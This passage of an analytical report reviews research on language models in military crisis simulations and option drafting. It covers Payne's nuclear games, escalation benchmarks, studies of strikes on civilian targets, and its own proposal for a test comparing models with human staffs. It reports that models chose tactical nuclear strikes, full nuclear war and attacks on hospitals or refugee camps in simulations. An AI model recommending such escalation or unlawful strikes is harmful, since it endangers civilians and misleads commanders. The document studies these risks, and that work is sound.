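The options that the software or the staff discarded have not been released. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether restrained options were never written, scored badly, or reached the commander and were rejected on their merits. They also cannot tell whether the lists of options include flexible deterrent options, the smaller steps that planners prepare in advance.

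Commands have good reasons to keep most of this secret, because an enemy who read the discarded options could learn a lot about the chosen plan. But a command could release two counts without describing any plan: how many of its lists included an option that avoided force when the software first wrote them, and how many still did when they reached the commander.

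## Crisis simulations in which models choose from a fixed list

Military commands keep their lists of options secret, so outside researchers have tested language models in invented crises instead. In most of these tests, the researchers write the options and the model picks from them. The tests can show how a model chooses, but not which options it would have proposed itself, because the researchers had already decided to include options such as a ceasefire or a nuclear strike.

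The results of these simulations have still shaped public debate about military AI, through headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The study behind that headline is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a professor of strategy at King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, Alpha and Beta. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

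On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. A side won outright if it gained enough territory.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 rungs. Payne gave each rung a number for scoring but showed the models only descriptions in words.

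| Part of the ladder | Rungs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions and withdrawals | 8 | Cease military activities and propose a ceasefire |
| Status quo | 1 | Return all forces to their pre-crisis positions |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Impose limited sanctions and freeze some assets |
| Nuclear signals, threats and first use | 5 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
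| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| Full nuclear war | 1 | Attack the capital and population centers |

Restrained options were available on every turn, but in about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions and withdrawals. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which models picked 45 times, or about 7% of the total.

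Payne concludes that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. That is slightly too strong, because at least one model sent all its forces back to where they started, which is a withdrawal in the ordinary sense. No model backed down further than that, even when it was losing, and none chose the ceasefire. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without escalating beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

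In 95% of games, at least one side reached the rung for tactical nuclear use or a higher one. A single choice at that level is enough for a game to count, even if the game lasted dozens of turns. Another of Payne's tables lists only 28 choices at that level that were followed by another turn. Even allowing for choices on final turns, which that table leaves out, most of the 650 choices were therefore well below that level. Two of the higher rungs are also threats rather than strikes.

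Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to full nuclear war. Payne explains this but also writes that GPT "proved willing" to go that far. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out the contradiction.

### Why the models may have avoided concessions

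The rules of the game made concessions expensive. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. Suppose Beta launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a score of 80. Leaving aside some adjustments for nuclear weapons, Alpha's results would look like this:

| Alpha's action | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a ceasefire | −15 | 95 in Beta's favor |
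| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 | 80 in Beta's favor |
| Launch an equal assault | 80 | None |
| Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | 175 | 95 in Alpha's favor |

The models didn't see the scores, but they saw the outcome of every earlier turn and could work out that the rules rewarded force. Heavier fighting destroyed more of a side's forces, so restraint did help preserve them. But the rules did not reward a settlement that left both sides better off. They also treated a ceasefire as a bigger concession than withdrawing every soldier, although a ceasefire can leave an army holding the ground it has taken.

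The seven scenarios all discouraged concessions. In one, allies would defect if the leader appeared weak. In another, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and the text included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". A human player who took these instructions seriously might not have offered concessions either.

Payne offers two other explanations. Training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may act as if any concession would ruin their reputation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, nuclear policy scholars, blame training data that heavily emphasizes coercion.

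A later set of games suggests that training data can't be the whole explanation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes three rounds between states run by models. In the first two, the players set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis, even after one state, Red, had received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the organizers explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. The new goal mattered much as the verb "seize" did in the battalion's order.

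Payne had no human players, so his games can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the rules. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) came closer in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* by giving six models the same briefings and lists of actions that groups of US graduate students had used in classroom simulations, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

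Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was largest for some of the models and moderate for the students. Since the students escalated too, part of the increase probably came from the scenarios. The students weren't military officers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a trained staff would have chosen.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. Its average action on Payne's scale was 78 in the open-ended games, just under a full conventional assault, and 200 in the games with a deadline, which is above moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. The scale is uneven, so a few nuclear choices can raise the average a lot.

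GPT-5.2's written reasons fit this pattern. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover." It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

The other two models hardly changed. Claude's average went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180. This evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that deadlines make language models aggressive in general.

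The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while in two of the four deadline scenarios the state or its government faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, though he thinks the models' consistent styles make the deadline the better explanation.

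*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides a cleaner test because it changed one feature of the game at a time. Four models played 80 games in each version. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. When the researchers told the models that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war. When they instead let the models communicate, 42.5% did.

These results matter for planning software because military orders usually contain a deadline, as the battalion's does. A model that looks restrained in tests without time limits may behave differently when given a real order. This effect can't be assumed without testing, since two of Payne's three models showed almost no change.

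### An older simulation and a prompt of fewer than fifty words

Much of this research follows a design from early 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations for 14 days, with the same model playing every nation. The nations chose from 27 actions, including peace talks, disarmament, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tested, which are now obsolete, built up their armed forces even though they could choose disarmament, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation.

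In that study, a peaceful action subtracts 2 points and a nuclear attack adds 60, so thirty peaceful actions cancel one attack. This weighting is sensible for measuring danger, but the average score doesn't show how often a model picked a restrained option. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-4's score was positive even though it took no violent actions and fewer than 5% of its actions were non-violent escalation.

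Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the design with a single small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether ordinary users could make it escalate less. They tried two methods, lowering the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Each line in the table is an average over ten simulations.

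| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Prompt to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 |

The de-escalation prompt had the model write strategies for reducing risk before it chose its actions. Escalation fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks, which had been rare, disappeared. Scores still rose over the 14 days, but they ended at 6.5 instead of 11.1.

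Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a model with little safety training to make the test hard, and it is encouraging that such an easy change worked. But they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave up everything would have scored well. The prompt also came close to stating which kind of answer the model's users wanted.

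*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. Wording that primed them for coercion raised the share of escalatory actions in all eight, while wording that stressed norms strongly reduced it. A planning staff also has to choose how to word its requests, and an officer under pressure to look tough may not choose wording that stresses norms.

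Low temperature makes a model favor its most likely answers, which is useful if you want a predictable choice but less useful if you want it to draft three different plans.

### Framing, order and missing answers in the nuclear benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) studied how much such details matter. The researchers, from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. Each scenario had several versions, and each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

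Half of the scenarios concern escalation and have five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them far more often. The combined share of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

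Framing had a modest effect. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. Changing the country seeking advice had a larger effect. For North Korea, 31% of answers were nuclear, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

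Answer order had little effect in the escalation questions. The researchers shuffled the options each time, so each position would have received 20% of the answers if order had no effect, and each received between about 17% and 23%. But in two-option questions about arms control, Llama picked the second option 65% of the time. A tool that always lists the attack first could therefore influence a model that ranks the options, as well as the officer who reads them.

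The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a serious flaw in a tool that recommends one option, but it may be less serious in a tool that drafts several, because a staff could run the same request five times and collect the different answers.

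In the test most relevant to drafting, a small one, the researchers added "None of the above" to a tenth of the scenarios and let the models write their own recommendation. The models rejected all the listed options in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on other subjects.

Two of the researchers then compared the 40 written proposals with the original options. For 28 of them, at least one researcher matched the proposal to the option the same model had usually picked before. Of the other 12, eight moved toward restraint or cooperation and four toward more force. Most proposals combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

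Most of the proposals resembled options already on the lists, which Jensen and colleagues regard as support for those lists. That is fair for a benchmark, but a commander may care most about the conditions attached to a proposal. All 14 of the arms control answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation, when the only choices had been to cooperate or not. Signing only if the other side allows inspections, for instance, is a different policy from signing unconditionally, and a negotiator would not want the two merged.

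The sample is too small to show how often a fixed list hides a restrained answer, but it suggests that the lists make models look a little more extreme than they are, because a model that would warn first and act later can choose only one of those steps.

### Unlawful strikes on the list

A list can also distort results by including options that a competent staff would never write. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war to study legal and moral risk. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played six nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30 and send unlimited messages.

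Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five hit military targets, five hit targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations, and five hit purely civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Only five actions would de-escalate the crisis, though nations could also choose to wait.

Llama ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Deliberate attacks on civilians violate the laws of war, so even one is alarming. Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from a strike on each kind of civilian or dual-use target. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough because the figure for each kind of target comes from only three past attacks, picked for their high death tolls.

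Llama and Gemini chose strikes on civilian targets far less often than random selection would. If six nations each took three actions per turn for 14 turns, they would take 252 actions. Picking at random from the 29 actions other than messages would produce about 43 strikes on civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9, but neither avoided these strikes reliably enough to be trusted with the decision. Compared with chance, they avoided dual-use targets much less, averaging about 15 to 17 strikes per simulation.

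Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The scenario also began with a surprise attack, so a nation that bombed an enemy airbase was often defending itself or an ally. The results are good evidence that these older models needed legal checks before anyone used them to select targets, but weaker evidence that the models tend to escalate in general.

### From choosing to drafting

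It is tempting to conclude from Payne's games that a model which never picks a concession would leave concessions out of a commander's option set. It might, or it might list them and rank them last. Take the earlier example of a navy that blockades an ally's port, and imagine two models:

| | Choice from the researchers' list | The model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | Strike | Strike, escort merchant ships, negotiate |
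| Model Y | Strike | Strike at night, strike by submarine, strike from long range |

Suppose two models draft options for a crisis and both recommend a strike, but only model X also lists negotiation. A simulation in which models choose from a fixed list would give both the same result, even though only model X's list would remind a commander that negotiation is possible.

There is a little evidence that Payne's models could resemble X. In one game, Claude considered a restrained course but rejected it, writing that backing down would teach its rivals that pressure works, and then escalated sharply. Payne has published the results, including about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning, so someone could count how often a model mentioned a ceasefire before choosing something else. Even a high count wouldn't settle whether the models resemble X, because they had just read a list of actions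 that included a ceasefire.

The inference can fail in the other direction too. A model that picks "refugee camp" from Drinkall's list might never propose bombing one if it had to write the plan itself, without the list to suggest it.

Good results on fixed-list tests may be even less reliable than bad ones. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini chose "no escalation" in 58% of its escalation answers, more than any other model. That is reassuring about its choices, but recognizing an option is easier than thinking of it, so a planning tool could pass every fixed-list test and still leave out the option to wait when drafting its own list. Open-answer studies, in which models write their own proposals, test for this more directly.

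### Playing a leader and advising one

The best objection to applying Payne's results to planning software may be that his models played heads of state, while the military wants models to assist a staff. A leader has to pick one action per turn and face the consequences, whereas an adviser can offer several and explain the risks of each. The same model could therefore act aggressively when told to play a leader and give balanced advice when told to assist one.

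Payne also described Beta's premier as unpredictable, dramatic and highly tolerant of risk, so a model that threatened nuclear war in that role may have been following the description. He responds that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which suggests that the character sketches weren't the main cause of the models' behavior. But both leaders worried about looking weak, so switching sides wouldn't have removed that pressure.

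The nuclear benchmark gives the objection some support. Models were asked for recommendations, and GPT-5.2, one of the models in Payne's games, almost never advised nuclear use. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to the model's role alone. In the benchmark, models answered one question at a time, with no rival gaining territory and no deadline.

Other evidence suggests that an advisory role doesn't guarantee restraint. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast the model as a strategic adviser, gave it a history of nine worsening rounds and asked for one action on a scale from passing to a nuclear launch. Some models recommended launching far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Launching was the winning move under the game's rules, so the answers partly reflect whether a model follows the incentives.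 But if the language of the request can change the advice that much, the adviser role can't have much steadying effect. The model that gave an aggressive first recommendation in the Army War College's crisis exercise was also only an adviser.

None of these studies ran the same crisis twice, once with the model as leader and once as adviser. Doing so with Payne's scenarios would take little effort and would show how much of the aggression comes from the role the model is given.

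Rivera and colleagues point out that the distinction may matter less in practice than in theory. If busy officials follow a model's advice with little thought, the model is effectively making the decisions. An adviser that gives a single recommendation is still choosing among options, as Payne's leaders were. Researchers have to ask it for the whole list to learn what it would leave out.

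## What happens when models write the options themselves

Few researchers have asked a model for a whole list of options and then checked what was on it. Most open-answer studies instead measure things like how much a model's advice changes when someone asks the same question twice. These studies still give some idea of what models propose when they aren't given a list to choose from.

### Asking the same question twenty times

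Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were harassing a damaged American destroyer and had fired light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra guards. The American commander had held fire. Each model wrote one paragraph recommending "one to a few" courses of action. The models, all now obsolete, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four from OpenAI.

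Shrivastava and colleagues used BERTScore to compare the meanings of answers, since two answers can give the same advice in different words. BERTScore turns each word into a set of numbers that depends on the sentence around it, and words with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then pairs each word in one answer with the closest word in the other and averages the similarities. The researchers subtracted the result from 1, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1.

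To learn what the scores in between meant, they altered ordinary answers to general questions in known ways:

| Change to the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.08 |
| Reorder words or sentences | 0.17 |
| Change the meaning but keep similar wording | 0.37 |

The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. They put the same question to each model 20 times, compared all 190 pairs of answers, and repeated the exercise 20 times. All five models scored far above the levels for synonyms and reordering. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 made the OpenAI models more consistent, but their answers still differed in meaning.

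Shrivastava and colleagues also wrote 20 versions of the question that meant the same thing and ran them at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all the randomness. The answers still varied roughly as much as reruns of a single question at a temperature of 0.2. Changing the crisis, the country and the model's role made the answers vary more, about as much as reruns at 0.6 or 0.8 for most models. The researchers write in their abstract that rewording can matter more than rerunning for most models. Their detailed results don't really support that, because rewording changed the answers less than rerunning did at the default temperature. Rewording is still a problem for a headquarters, where two officers could phrase the same question differently and get different advice even at a temperature of zero.

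### What the scores miss

The score measures how much two answers differ, but not whether one is more escalatory. In one pair from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, both answers relied mainly on diplomacy through the United Nations and direct talks with China. A pair from GPT-4o mini scored almost the same, 0.72, but one answer was to send more ships to ensure "overwhelming force" and the other was to move the American ships away. Only the second pair would give a president very different ideas about how far to escalate.

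The sample answers are more informative about escalation than the scores. Shrivastava and colleagues print five pairs of answers from the reruns, and all ten answers include some contact with China. None recommends firing first, even though the instructions asked for "orders for engaging". The researchers chose these pairs to show a range of scores, not at random. Still, the answers show that models can propose talks without being given a list of options.

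It is less clear whether the president would have received a restrained option. Several answers combine talks with military reinforcements, such as extra ships, in a single paragraph. A president who wanted the talks without the reinforcements would have to think of separating the two.

### What the experts and models wrote in their own words

The crisis came from an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts played the scenario in 48 teams and three OpenAI models simulated similar teams. The players advised the president twice, first during the standoff and again after an AI-controlled American weapon had killed Chinese militia members.

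Only part of this was open-answer. Both times, teams described the outcome they wanted in their own words, and the second time they also wrote an overall response plan. They then ticked actions from lists, such as "hold fire unless fired upon" or "economic punishment". The published comparison of people and models uses the 21 actions on those lists and leaves out the written plans. The study therefore belongs mostly with the fixed-list simulations, although its written answers are the beginnings of a better test.

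When choosing from the lists, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' rate of selection closely on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels, so matching the experts on more actions didn't make it the safest adviser.

### The nearest recent studies

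Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 have had models draft several options and then coded each one for escalation. The closest is the small "None of the above" test by Jensen and colleagues, in which only one of the models' 40 written proposals contained any nuclear element, including a threat. But each model wrote one proposal, after reading the researchers' options, so the test doesn't show what a model's full list of options would contain.

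Vidra and colleagues generated several plans for each of 50 scenarios, including a humanitarian evacuation, but did not use a language model. Their doctrinal score covers factors such as clear objectives, supplies, risk and timing, but has no separate measure of escalation, so a plan that widened the war could score well. Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, gave models and military officers the same ten disguised historical battles, but scored how well each understood cause and effect.

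There is therefore no good estimate of how often current models leave restrained options off the lists they write. The ways this could happen are easier to describe, and evidence supports some of them.

### How an option can go missing

The wording of the goal probably matters most. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without three priorities from the president, in this order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding the priorities lowered GPT-4's likelihood of choosing each of two orders to hold fire by 24 percentage points. GPT-3.5 became 17 points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The first two priorities seem to have outweighed the instruction to avoid escalation.

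Describing a situation as a loss or a gain can also affect what models choose. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing a loss tended to match the other side's move, while models facing a gain tended to negotiate. They escalated only once in more than 700 decisions across three scenarios. Models chose from lists in both studies, and also in Elbaum and Panter's, where a short prompt about de-escalation lowered the model's scores. The goal probably affects drafts as well as choices, but nobody has measured its effect on drafts.

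The evidence that role descriptions affect a model's choices is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams chose. Newer models may follow such descriptions more closely. Shrivastava and colleagues sometimes told the model that its orders would take effect automatically, but they also changed the country and the crisis in the same experiment, so the effect of the role alone is unknown.

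The documents a model is given can narrow the options it proposes. Many planning tools search a library and give the model the few passages that best match the request. Suppose a command's library holds 40 plans for strikes and two for negotiations, and an officer asks for "options to defeat the blockade". The five closest passages may all come from strike plans, which could make the model less likely to propose talks. The open-answer studies gave every model a fixed briefing, so they can't show how large this effect is.

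A request for exactly three options can also cut off a longer list. If a model would have listed strike, escort, mine clearance and negotiation in that order, the request removes negotiation. The same request can pad a short list, because a model that would have listed only two options has to add a third. A format with no field for waiting, like the one in COA-GPT, excludes waiting no matter how many options the officer requests.

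Low randomness makes rare options rarer. Suppose one early word decides whether a draft turns toward force or toward talks, and at a temperature of 1 the model chooses force nine times as often. Lowering the temperature to T raises those odds to the power of 1/T:

| Temperature | Odds of force against talks | Drafts that propose talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
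| 0.2 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |

Real drafts depend on many words, so the drop would rarely be this clean. If force is the rare choice, a low temperature removes that instead, which may partly explain why Elbaum and Panter's simulations became calmer when they lowered it.

A model may refuse to write about force. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models and found that they differ in how often they refuse military questions. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that wording also affects whether models refuse, though it tested them on drone and satellite images and did not ask them to draft plans. A refusal would usually remove an escalatory option, so it could make the list of options look more restrained than the situation justifies. Commanders should know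 when a model has refused, because a missing strike option can also lead to a bad decision.

### The odds of missing a restrained option

Suppose a model writes one option per draft, and 10% of its drafts propose something restrained. If a staff collects three independent drafts, the chance that none is restrained is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. With ten drafts, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

| Share of drafts that are restrained | Missing from all 3 | Missing from all 10 | Missing from all 30 |
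|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | Almost never |

A model that can propose negotiation may still leave it out of most three-option sets. A staff that wanted a 95% chance of seeing an option that appears in 10% of drafts would need 29 drafts. Software can write 29 drafts quickly, but someone has to sort them, and a filter that keeps the most common ideas would discard the rare one.

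More drafts can turn up an option that earlier ones missed by chance, but not one that the request excludes. If the goal or the format rules out waiting altogether, a thousand drafts will all omit it, and the staff can get it only by changing the request. It would make sense to use some of the 29 drafts to try other wordings of the goal and a second model.

### Why three options in one answer are not three drafts

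The calculation assumes that the model writes each draft without the others in its input. But when an officer asks for three options at once, the model's input includes the first option when it writes the second, and both when it writes the third. If the first option is a night strike, the next two may well be strikes too, one by submarine and one from long range.

Suppose that restrained options make up 10% of all the options in a large number of three-option answers. The chance that an answer contains none depends on how they are grouped:

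| How restrained options are grouped | Answers with no restrained option |
|---|---|
| They always come in threes, in the same answer | 90% |
| They fall at random | 73% |
| No answer ever contains more than one | 70% |

Grouping can therefore make things a good deal worse than the simple calculation suggests, but only slightly better.

One advantage of asking for all the options in a single answer is that the model can avoid repeating one it has already written. If an officer asks for three options that differ as much as possible, the model might include a restrained one every time, so that restrained options make up a third of the total. That option could still be a token one, like the throwaways that human staffs write beside the plan their commander wants.

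Some evidence suggests that having a model write different voices in one answer doesn't add much variety. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, one model wrote the whole discussion for each simulated team. Almost every player spoke once, and they rarely disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Instructions to disagree more didn't help. GPT-4 wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, so current models may do better still. A staff that wants several independent views should still start a new conversation for each one, without showing the model what it wrote before.

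### A test that would settle the matter

A useful test would give models and human staffs the same scenario, collect many sets of options from each, and count how many sets contain a restrained option. The blockade of an ally's port would work well, because nobody has yet ordered a strike and waiting, warning and negotiating are all still possible. The crisis should be invented or well disguised so that models can't copy a famous answer. Doumanas and colleagues removed the names, dates and places from their ten battles, and the models never identified a battle when asked.

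Each current model would write 100 separate drafts with one option each and 100 answers with three options each. Comparing the two sets would show how much the options in one answer depend on one another. The researchers would then repeat the drafts, changing one thing at a time, such as the goal, the documents or the model's temperature setting.

The human staffs would receive the same papers and write three options without seeing the models' work. Finding enough staffs would be the hardest part. The Fort Leavenworth trial of mission analysis reported in Small Wars Journal had one team on each side, too few to show how much staffs normally vary. If half the staffs list a restrained option, a sample of 20 would give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Using 48, the number of teams in Lamparth and colleagues' game, would reduce it to 14, which is enough to detect a large difference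 between people and models but not a small one.

Coding the options also needs care. Two experts should do it separately, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each option, and an editor should put everything into the same format so that the style doesn't give the author away. Earlier studies suggest some rules for the coders:

- Define restraint before reading any answers. Lamparth and colleagues counted preserving the status quo and gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, and they acknowledge that their categories are subjective. Under a definition that treats holding the present level as restraint, at least the first would change sides.
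- Code what an option would do, not how it sounds. Solopova and colleagues found that all six of their models justified their choices mainly in the language of cooperation and stability, even as those choices became more severe. Their six-level severity scale would be a good starting point.
- Split mixed packages into parts. "Open talks and send a second carrier" should not count as a restrained option simply because it mentions talks.
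- Report how often the coders disagree. In Jensen and colleagues' test, both experts matched a proposal to the model's usual answer in 20 cases, and only one of them did in another eight.

If 60% of human sets and 25% of model sets contained a restrained option, that would be strong evidence that the model narrows the choice. If the two shares were about equal, the problem would lie in the scenario or in military planning generally. A higher share for the models would be a good reason to use them. The researchers should repeat the test with several crises, including one in which waiting would clearly be a mistake, because a model could do well on the test by adding "negotiate" to every list, whether or not it suited the crisis.

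Researchers could take an easier first step now. Shrivastava and colleagues have published all their models' answers, including 2,000 to the original version of the crisis, and nobody seems to have coded them for escalation. Lamparth and colleagues have also released their data, except for information that could violate the human players' privacy. If the data include the teams' written plans, a few coders could compare what experts and models proposed in nearly the same crisis. This wouldn't replace the full test, because the models are old and each answer is a single paragraph, but it would give the first real estimate of how often experts and models leave restraint out of their proposals.

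## How lists of options have steered presidents and test subjects

A fair comparison between language models and human staffs has to start with the lists that staffs write. In two well-documented decisions, people wrote a president's list of options without a language model. The 2009 list lacked the option the president wanted, and the 2020 list included one that the people who wrote it reportedly didn't expect the president to take.

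### The Afghanistan review of 2009

In the fall of 2009, the United States had 68,000 troops in Afghanistan, and President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send more. Global Issues' *Obama Weighs Options as Afghan War Enters Ninth Year* (2009) reports that General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, and General David Petraeus, the head of Central Command, wanted more than 100,000 for a counterinsurgency campaign. A small group of hand-picked planners, almost all of them graduates of advanced military planning courses, had worked out the numbers behind McChrystal's request.

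McChrystal offered three sizes of reinforcement and recommended the middle one:

| Extra troops | Resulting total |
|---|---|
| About 10,000, mainly to train Afghan forces | 78,000 |
| 40,000 | 108,000 |
| 80,000 or slightly more | At least 148,000 |

The gap between 10,000 and 40,000 surprised some people in the White House. In a New York Times article that the National Security Forum reposted, Peter Baker quotes a senior official who wondered why there was no option near 25,000 and answered that it would have been too tempting. This is one anonymous official's suspicion, and no planner has admitted to leaving the number out on purpose.

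Vice President Joe Biden and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed a version with 20,000 troops. The journalist Bob Woodward writes in *Obama's Wars* that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman, tried to keep it from the White House and that Obama had to ask for it.

By the eighth review meeting, on November 11, Obama had spent two months asking for a range of options. According to an account HuffPost carried, he wanted choices that would limit US involvement and provide a way out, but his three top military advisers kept pressing for 40,000 troops. He later told aides that military leaders were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted."

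By then the list had grown to four troop numbers: 20,000, 30,000 to 35,000, 40,000 and 85,000. In Woodward's account, Obama complained that he really had only one option, because everyone had agreed that two of the four weren't feasible and the other two were variations on 40,000. Mullen protested that the military had tried to present a range. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, later rejected the suspicion that the military had coordinated a campaign to limit the president's choices. The participants mostly agree on which options were on the list but disagree about why those options were chosen.

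Obama complained mainly about timing that day. The Gazette's *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge* reports that more than two weeks earlier he had asked for a plan to send troops in and pull them out quickly, with a fixed date for the first withdrawals. The charts in front of him showed no such plan. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2009), which reprinted Baker's article, describes a curve on which reinforcements arrived over 18 months and left so slowly that US forces would stay for years. "I want this pushed to the left," Obama said.

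On December 1 Obama announced 30,000 more troops, most of whom would arrive within about six months, and said that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. The most important thing missing from the planners' options was a date, which they could have left out even if they had offered ten different troop numbers. Obama got one because he already knew what he wanted and kept asking for it.

The list was only one of several pressures on Obama. In *The Essence of Obama's War*, a thesis based on interviews, Vika also points to the leak of McChrystal's assessment and to pressure from Congress, and finds that a political solution had too little support among the people closest to Obama. The final number of troops was 10,000 below the recommendation, so the list did not settle the matter. But it probably helped keep the debate on how many troops to add, even though some of Obama's advisers doubted that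 he should add many at all.

### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

In late December 2019, an attack by an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq killed an American contractor and wounded four US service members. Pentagon officials gave President Donald Trump a list of possible responses. It included strikes on Iranian ships, on missile facilities and on militias in Iraq, according to Business Insider's summary of a New York Times report. It also included killing General Qassem Soleimani, the leader of the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad.

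According to the Times report, which Firstpost reprinted, killing Soleimani was the most extreme option on the list, and officials didn't think Trump would take it. On December 28 he rejected it and approved airstrikes on a militia. A few days later, he watched television coverage of Iranian-backed attacks on the US Embassy in Baghdad. By late on January 2 he had chosen the option he first rejected, and a US drone strike killed Soleimani early the next morning, Baghdad time.

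The best-known explanation for the option's presence is that officials used it to make the others look moderate, but the evidence for this is weaker than many retellings suggest. The Times wrote that Pentagon officials have often offered presidents improbable options for that purpose. Business Insider turned this description of a general habit into a claim about this case. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, was more careful, saying only that officials were "perhaps" hoping to push Trump toward a middle course.

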